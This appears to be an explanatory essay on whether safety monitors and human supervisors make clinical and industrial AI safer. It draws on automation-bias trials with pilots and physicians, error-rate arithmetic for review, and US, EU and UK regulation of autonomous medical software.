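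A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard has to recognise what is on the road, which usually takes machine learning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same trouble. A simple emergency brake depends less on them, but it brakes abruptly and does not prevent every kind of accident.

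A simple monitor can check some decision support systems but not others. When a program proposes a drug and a dose, the monitor can read the same facts, such as age, weight and recorded allergies, and enforce a maximum dose. A similar check could have caught the doubled treatment times in Panama. When a program looks for a tumour in a scan, no simple rule can establish whether one is there. A second learned system might help, but its developers would have to show that it does not miss the same tumours.

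A safety case can show which of these parts a claim relies on. Suppose a hospital claims that a learned prescribing system, running unsupervised, will give penicillin to an allergic patient in fewer than one order in a million. This depends on three other claims: that the monitor blocks penicillin whenever the record lists an allergy, that the records are complete, and that a doctor responds in time when an order is blocked. The hospital can test the monitor and might prove its rule correct. But suppose an audit finds that the records omit the allergy for one allergic patient in 1,000. If one patient in ten is allergic, up to one order in 10,000 could give penicillin to an allergic patient despite the monitor, a hundred times the claimed rate. Retraining the model would not help much, since it relies on the same records. The hospital would have to improve the records, add another check or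 give up the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose that operators count minor violations, such as a car passing within a metre of a pedestrian, as early warnings that a safety case is wrong. The hospital could count the prescribing system's blocked orders. A sudden rise after an update would be a reason to withdraw the new version before an unsafe order got past the monitor.

Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000) gave engineers three options in order of preference: replacing the AI with something else, containing it with conventional safety equipment if the customer refuses, and withdrawing from the project if that is impossible. Capable learned systems have since made the first option less attractive, but designers can often make the second possible by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous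 shuttle bus. On a public road, both the bus and its guard need machine learning to recognise everything around the bus, but neither needs it if the bus runs on its own fenced track.

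## Does a human supervisor make these systems safer?

When designers can't build a simple safety monitor, they usually rely on a person to check the system's output. A person can notice things that no rule covers, such as an allergy bracelet on a patient's wrist. But a person can also approve a wrong recommendation or overrule a right one, so supervision makes a system safer only if it prevents more harm than it adds. Researchers have mostly tested this by mixing wrong advice with right advice and counting how many people follow the wrong advice.

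### Early experiments on flight simulators

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. Each student had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

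Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* that students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, against 84 for students without it. But the aid also caused mistakes that students working alone hardly ever made. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the instruments in front of them showed they were wrong.

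The students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time, and they still followed it, so blind faith does not explain their behaviour. Warning users that a system is fallible may therefore do little good if they are busy and checking takes effort.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. These pilots came close to Borenstein's hypothetical operator, who does whatever the computer suggests.

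### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar test that Dratsch and colleagues ran on 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so experience helped but did not solve the problem.

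Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. An ordinary model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3. If both effects held in practice, a model would do more good than harm only if it misled clinicians in fewer than about one case in five. Some clinicians also saw an image meant to explain each prediction. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased model, and the difference between this fall and the 11.3-point fall without explanations could easily be due to chance.

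These experiments predate the use of language models in hospitals. Newer trials use models that are right more often and produce more fluent arguments, but the results are much the same. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since the other three recommendations were sound, the drop on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. About 70 per cent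 of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

Citing sources may make a system safer, because the doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing a language model's answer and citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

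The danger was wrong answers with convincing sources. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the model's citations seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the second group may simply contain harder questions. Even so, a physician who reads a source and finds that it agrees with the software has done what a careful supervisor is supposed to do, and may still accept a wrong answer.

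Explanations have a mixed record too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The researchers concluded that such reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists accepted about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25 and 31 per cent of those with little or no explanation. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since the model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it did not. Results were worst with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the first was wrong, radiologists gave it as their diagnosis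 at least 63 per cent of the time. These comparisons are rough because the model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format.

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) controlled for this by running the AI in the background even when the doctor could not see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the AI visible and 62.3 per cent without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not, so blaming the software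 for every shared error would considerably overstate its influence. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance, and the study's affiliations include the system's maker.

Studies that plant errors may also exaggerate the problem, because real systems are not wrong in half of all cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment and those who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but similar notes do not show whether they caught its mistakes. Rare errors may be harder to catch, since a reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit,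 Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful AI advice on 225 physicians and found that expertise and the power to decide are not sufficient protection on their own.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer who misses many errors may still lower the error rate. Suppose a prescribing system handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them, or 2 per cent, wrong. A reviewer checks every case and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct outputs, which adds 98 errors. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the system's errors, 80 remain, so the total is 178 and the error rate falls to 1.78 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent, 140 remain, so the total is 238 and the error rate rises to 2.38 per cent.

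In general, if the system's error rate is *p*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs, the final error rate is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*w*.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *c*, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, is greater than (1 − *p*)*w*/*p*, which is 49 per cent in this example (0.0098/0.02). The students in Skitka's experiment rejected about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated 46 per cent of the mislabelled mammograms correctly. Chanda's physicians kept their own right answer in 65 per cent of cases when the system gave a wrong one. The three studies measured different things, but the first two results are below 49 per cent and the third is above it.

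Human review becomes harder to justify as a system becomes more accurate. Suppose a system errs in 50 of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects all 50 errors but also overturns 1 per cent of the correct outputs. The reviewer has then introduced about 100 new errors, roughly twice as many as the system made.

The 1 per cent may also be optimistic. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 cases, or 2.3 per cent. Its help turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones and reduced accuracy in 32. Another 4,327 were right with and without it, which leaves 428 that were presumably wrong both times. If so, the pathologists finished with 460 errors, and the model had been right in at least 340 of those cases, which means they rejected more than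 6 per cent of its correct answers. The model helped them a great deal, but they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting everything it proposed. A hospital could not assume the same would hold, since a model may do worse on everyday cases than on those in a trial.

### When some errors are far worse than others

The calculation so far treats every error alike. Suppose instead that 10 of the prescribing system's 200 errors would give penicillin to a severely allergic patient, and the other 190 would give someone a slightly less suitable drug. Suppose also that each severe error counts as 100 units of harm and each mild one as 1.

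| | Errors | Severe errors | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 10 | 1,190 |
| Reviewer catches 30% of errors, including 9 severe ones | 238 | 1 | 337 |
| Reviewer catches 60% of errors, but no severe ones | 178 | 10 | 1,168 |
| The same, and one wrongly overturned output causes a severe error | 178 | 11 | 1,267 |

The reviewer who catches only 30 per cent of errors increases the total number of errors but removes most of the harm, while the one who catches 60 per cent achieves almost nothing, and a single bad mistake makes that review harmful. Pharmacists look for dangers such as allergies, so the second row is plausible for prescribing. In other fields, the severe errors may be rare and unfamiliar, and so the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss. Most of the trials report overall accuracy, which is not enough to tell which row of the table describes a real hospital.

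### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on whether a person and a system together do better than either alone, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that results from studies with different scoring systems could be averaged.

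People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When recognising birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while those who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't, which would raise *w* in the formula above. Showing an explanation or the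 AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

The experiments are now old for this field, and many involved students or paid online workers. Their average result would probably be different today, because AI outperforms people on more tasks than it did in 2023. But the pattern has largely held up in later medical trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources. Physicians scored only 76 per cent with GPT-4, compared with 74 per cent without it and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone, according to *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

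Later trials found more benefit for the doctors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 in a second trial by Goh's group scored higher on patient care decisions but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

All of these were written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and set them down. That is a large part of a doctor's work, so beating doctors on written cases doesn't show that a model could run a clinic.

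### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability can also change after the system arrives. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined only how well doctors performed with the AI off, at four Polish centres that had introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. The measure was the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

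Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 examinations done without AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The result is more worrying because the doctors were experienced.

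The study is still a before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the kinds of patients examined without AI. It also doesn't show that AI made care worse overall, since the doctors may have found more adenomas with the AI on. The loss matters when the system fails or when someone expects the doctor to notice what the system missed. These doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the reviewer in the prescribing example became a fifth less able to catch errors, a catch rate of 60 per cent would drop to 48 per cent, just below break-even.

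Supervisors also need to be able to tell from experience when a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this on 223 physicians. An AI had supposedly labelled 60 fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered if treated and 20 per cent if untreated, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50.

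In the second experiment the drug did nothing, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated it at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when the right answer was zero. The AI's labels cannot fully explain these ratings, because the physicians overrated the drug for both groups, and people often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues concede that trusting the label may have been sensible, because the disease was invented and the physicians knew nothing else about it. But many physicians still believed the label at the end, after seeing 60 results.

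### The case for letting systems act alone

Human error is the first reason to consider autonomy. Spitzer and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. A system that makes fewer such errors than doctors could save many lives, but on the evidence above, it could save fewer if a doctor had to approve every output.

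Review also takes time and staff. If an urgent treatment waits two hours for approval, the delay may harm a patient for whom the recommendation was right, and the formula above does not include this harm. In a town with no specialist, the alternative to an unsupervised diagnosis may be no diagnosis. Some decisions, such as a reactor trip, are too fast for anyone to approve, so engineers have to supervise them beforehand by deciding when the system may act.

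The best evidence on staffing comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without AI, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The trial is strong evidence that AI can replace some of the human effort in screening, but it does not support removing the radiologists, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

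Direct evidence about autonomous diagnosis is much weaker. GPT-4's 92 per cent and the lung model's 2.3 per cent error rate come from studies that scored the systems' answers. They do not measure what would happen to patients if those answers took effect, including patients whose records were wrong or who had a condition the test did not cover.

### Shared errors, rare cases and accountability

A doctor who is wrong about a drug endangers their own patients, but if 1,000 hospitals run the same model, an update can introduce the same mistake at all of them at once. The model may still do better than the doctors on average, but a second opinion from another copy will not expose the error.

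Human reviewers are useful here even if each misses nearly every mistake. If 1,000 reviewers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99 per cent. A single report to the supplier could then protect patients everywhere, as long as the supplier acts on it. This is a better argument for supervision than the protection it gives any one patient. The argument is weaker if reviewers tend to make the same mistake as the model, as the Spanish doctors often did even without seeing the AI's suggestion.

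Rare, severe cases are a further reason for caution, because a system could beat doctors in every small trial and still make a fatal error that they would not. Claiming fewer than one fatal error in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 error-free cases, and most of the trials are far smaller. Spitzer's radiologists saw 20 different cases, and Chanda's physicians saw 320 different questions. The Swedish trial was large enough, but radiologists took part in it, so it did not test the system alone.

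Autonomy also raises the problem of who is responsible for a mistake, though supervision does not settle it very fairly. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments with mock juries. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, 72.9 per cent of jurors sided with the patient, and 78.7 per cent did so when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had missed the problem too. This is not unreasonable, since a flag from the AI is some evidence that the problem was visible. But fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they knew how often the AI was wrong, which suggests that jurors who didn't know had assumed it was rarely wrong.

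This creates a bad incentive, because a radiologist who expects to be sued after disagreeing with the AI may order a scan the patient does not need and stop acting as a check on false alarms. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim also cites, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that bought it or the regulator. The supervisor can thus be blamed for a system that someone else chose. Letting the system act alone might be fairer, but only if the law then held the supplier or the hospital responsible.

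### What a supervisor needs

Supervision works best when the reviewer has time. The physicians in Goh's study made better decisions with GPT-4 but took longer, and the Spanish consultations ran about 11 per cent longer with AI. Yet buyers usually want these systems to save time. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations a day at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, more than ten people could do in a working day. Reviewing only the most dangerous tenth would take one person about eight hours, but the other 900 would be unsupervised, and the hospital would need separate evidence that they were safe.

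The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system. A follow-up trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw a red, amber or green light and a score for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but they had also seen a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the lights. Other models may also share ChatGPT's mistakes, and a laboratory result or a conversation with the patient would be more independent.

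Asking for the reviewer's own opinion first is an easy way to get an independent view, but it isn't reliable. Chanda's physicians had all committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that conflicted with the model's.

Human supervisors make these systems safer only if they can overrule them in practice. A radiologist who faces a lawsuit for disagreeing with the system has less authority than the job description suggests, and an officer who must approve a list of targets in minutes may have almost no authority. At Minab, staff reportedly had alerts about outdated intelligence, but officials put speed first.

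Skills fade without practice, so hospitals could have doctors do some of their work with the system off, and track the results as Budzyń and colleagues did. A sense of responsibility also seems to help. In simulator tests by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation bias*, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

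A hospital can measure whether its supervision works by planting known errors among the real recommendations and stopping any the reviewer misses before they reach a patient. If a reviewer caught 60 out of 100, the true catch rate would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent, just above the break-even point in the prescribing example. The hospital would also have to count the correct recommendations the reviewer overturned and include some planted errors serious enough to kill a patient.

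## What do current rules restrict in medicine and industry?

In 1987, a draft policy from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used human review to decide which medical software to regulate. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023), the policy exempted programs that left room for "competent human intervention" from registration and from notifying the agency before sale. Makers of programs that excluded such intervention had to notify the agency. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) quotes a 1989 draft, under which a person had to be able to step in "before any impact on human health occurs", for example by using clinical judgement to check the output. The known recommendations of the Boden Report, published the same year, include nothing so specific.

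By 1996 the agency was having trouble applying the test. Software had become so complex that it was hard to tell when practitioners understood a program well enough to notice a serious error. Congress replaced the test in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Under this law, decision support software is not a medical device, and the FDA cannot regulate it as one, if it meets four conditions:

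- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors or laboratory instruments.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The old policy required only that a person could intervene. The independent review condition also requires that the person can see why the software made its recommendation, which is close to what Fox wanted in 1990. Neural networks make it hard to meet. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes an early FDA draft saying that users should be able to reach the same recommendation on their own, and warns that inscrutable algorithms are eroding the exemption.

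In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the law strictly, requiring software to offer more than one recommendation to escape regulation (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The agency also announced that it would regulate some predictive tools whose status had been unclear, including those for sepsis. *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software* (Friedman, 2024) describes two petitions against this guidance. In one, the petitioners argued that the FDA had misread the law by using the condition on recommendations to disqualify all software for urgent decisions. They said urgency belonged under the condition on independent review, which a manufacturer could satisfy by being open enough about its software.

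In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and gave the petitioners part of what they wanted. The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not seek public comment before issuing the new guidance, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) called unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Software may now give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) also moves urgency to the condition on independent review. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails that condition because a professional is unlikely to have time to check it, so the result is much the same as before.

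### An allergy warning and a sepsis alarm

The FDA lists drug-allergy warnings among its examples of exempt software. A program of this kind might compare each new prescription with the allergies in a patient's record and warn the doctor about a conflict. It would use no images or signals, take its facts from the record and approved drug labels, and leave the decision to the doctor. It could also show which allergy and which label caused the warning. Because the program is exempt, a company could sell it without first giving the agency any evidence that it works.

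A program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is a regulated device, because it gives a specific diagnosis when the doctor has little time to check it. Epic's sepsis model fits this description. Urgency alone can determine whether the FDA enforces its rules. The agency does not intend to enforce them against software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but it does regulate the same software if the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

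The penicillin system would probably escape regulation as long as a doctor had to sign its orders. The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules against a very similar example, software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Allergies are not among the inputs listed. The example is only an illustration, and the guidance also recommends that the inputs should not omit material information, but the developer decides what is material and the FDA does not check before sale. If the system sent its orders without a doctor, it would replace the doctor's judgement and need authorisation. American law thus requires approval for unsupervised medical software, and otherwise relies mostly on the doctor to catch a missing rule.

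Industry groups have long objected that the test does not depend enough on risk. RAPS's *Industry Raises Concerns With FDA Draft Guidance* reports the Clinical Decision Support Coalition's complaint that the agency had abandoned an international scheme based on the seriousness of the disease and the software's role. The current examples illustrate the complaint, since software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt while software that diagnoses a sinus infection from the sound of a cough is a device. The distinction has a rationale, because a cancer specialist has time to read the studies behind the ranking, but no doctor can check an analysis of sound waves by ear.

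Cooley criticises the agency for citing only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias, even though doctors make urgent decisions all the time. That paper alone is weak evidence, but newer trials support the concern. They also suggest that the exemption is too generous, since physicians in Qazi's and Chanda's trials often accepted wrong answers despite having time or sources to check them.

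FDA-authorised products still depend on doctors. According to the wording Friedman collected from these products, one that predicts deterioration in intensive care is "for reference only", and clinicians should not base treatment on its predictions alone. Many devices also reach the market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an earlier product, often without a new clinical trial.

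### Where software may act alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing a specialist or having another test in a year.

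The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, published the trial behind the decision with colleagues in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, and compared the software's results with specialists' grading of more detailed images. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.4 per cent) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5 per cent). Of the 581 people it cleared, 25, or about one in 23, should have seen a specialist.

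This error rate would be intolerable in a system that prescribed penicillin, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, and a second test a year later may catch what the first one missed. A false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist. Many patients would otherwise have no eye examination. The FDA also limited the system to adults without a previous diagnosis and to a particular camera, which keeps its use close to the conditions of the trial. The trial did not measure whether the system saved anyone's sight.

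Utah has gone further by letting software renew prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic under a programme that can waive state rules for AI experiments. Patients with chronic conditions answer questions from the software, which can renew about 190 common drugs but not controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without a doctor's review, but it passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

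Renewing a prescription is safer than choosing a drug, because a doctor has already chosen it and the patient has already taken it. But the patient may since have become pregnant or developed kidney disease, and 250 reviews are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. Doctronic also told the state that its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, but those cases were not renewals, and a plan that matches a doctor's may still be wrong.

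The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physician input posed serious risks to patients and doctors. Utah argues that its prescription-renewal programme is needed because patients become ill when they run out of medicine while waiting for a routine renewal. Both could be right, and the state could settle the question by publishing how many renewals went wrong and how many lapses in treatment the programme prevented. But Utah can waive only its own rules. States regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA considers software a device if it makes recommendations to patients rather than professionals. A program that prescribes seems to fall under both state and federal rules.

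### Decisions that states reserve for people

In California, health insurers may use AI to review claims, but since January 2025 only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Illinois passed a broader law in August 2025 that prohibits AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as keeping notes.

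California's law restricts only decisions that go against the patient, so software may still approve a claim by itself. The law's protection depends on how carefully a professional reviews the decisions against the patient. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna, who were formally responsible for each denial, had used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying the system sped up payment for common tests and treatments.

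The Illinois law avoids this difficulty by banning the activity outright. The ban also keeps people who cannot find or afford a therapist from using a licensed AI service, and some of them may use a general-purpose chatbot instead. Whether the law protects patients depends on whether the banned services would have been better or worse for these people than what they do now.

### The European Union's AI Act

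The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows AI in safety-critical work but puts stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into this class because Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does for emergency patient triage and for safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, as most medical decision software does.

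Article 14 requires a company to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice strange behaviour, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not generally require a person to approve each output. A system that acts unless stopped could comply if someone was watching and could realistically stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 comes close to Thompson's demand for effective supervision, but it sets no minimum rate at which supervisors must catch errors, so the kind of oversight that failed in the trials can formally satisfy it.

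As of December 2026, none of this is in force for high-risk systems. The duties were due to start from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amending regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. Civil-society groups had objected that the wider package of changes weakened protections Parliament had already passed. Industry had a fair point about the missing standards, but the delay leaves people without the protection the duties would have given them.

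The bans on certain practices, the duties for general-purpose models and the rules on telling people they are dealing with a chatbot do apply, but they would do little to stop a hospital's software from recommending the wrong drug.

Even after the new dates, many systems will remain outside the rules. If a company sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a prescribing system in 2030 that was not designed to comply with Article 14. The original Act makes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 whatever their age.

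The July regulation also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This distinction can be difficult to apply. For example, the expert system at BP's Grangemouth plant was meant to improve efficiency, but bad advice from it might conceivably have endangered the operators. Machinery has moved to separate legislation, to which the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

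Until then, Europe relies on its medical device law, which is stricter than America's in one respect. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes how the law ranks decision software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it moves to IIb if an error could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An outside body must assess products in all three classes. The EU's highest court has also confirmed that software that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications or excessive doses may be a medical device. Allergy warning software that companies can sell in America without approval may therefore need an outside assessment in Europe.

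This difference may shrink. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make the device rules less burdensome and change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. Manufacturers complain of long waits and duplicate paperwork. Slow assessments can also harm patients by delaying systems that would have caught errors.

### The United Kingdom

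Britain has no general AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software under rules from 2002, which put many products in the lowest risk class and let manufacturers certify those products themselves. The agency has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents. A national commission has since made recommendations on AI in health care.

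Under the National Health Service's own safety standards for health software in England, the manufacturer must identify the hazards and write a clinical safety case, as Fox and Thomson had proposed. The organisation that installs the software must do the same for its own use. The hospital's duty is more relevant to North Staffordshire, where the planning system's figures were right but the staff misread them. A safety case written before the system went into use should have covered what the treatment time on the printout meant.

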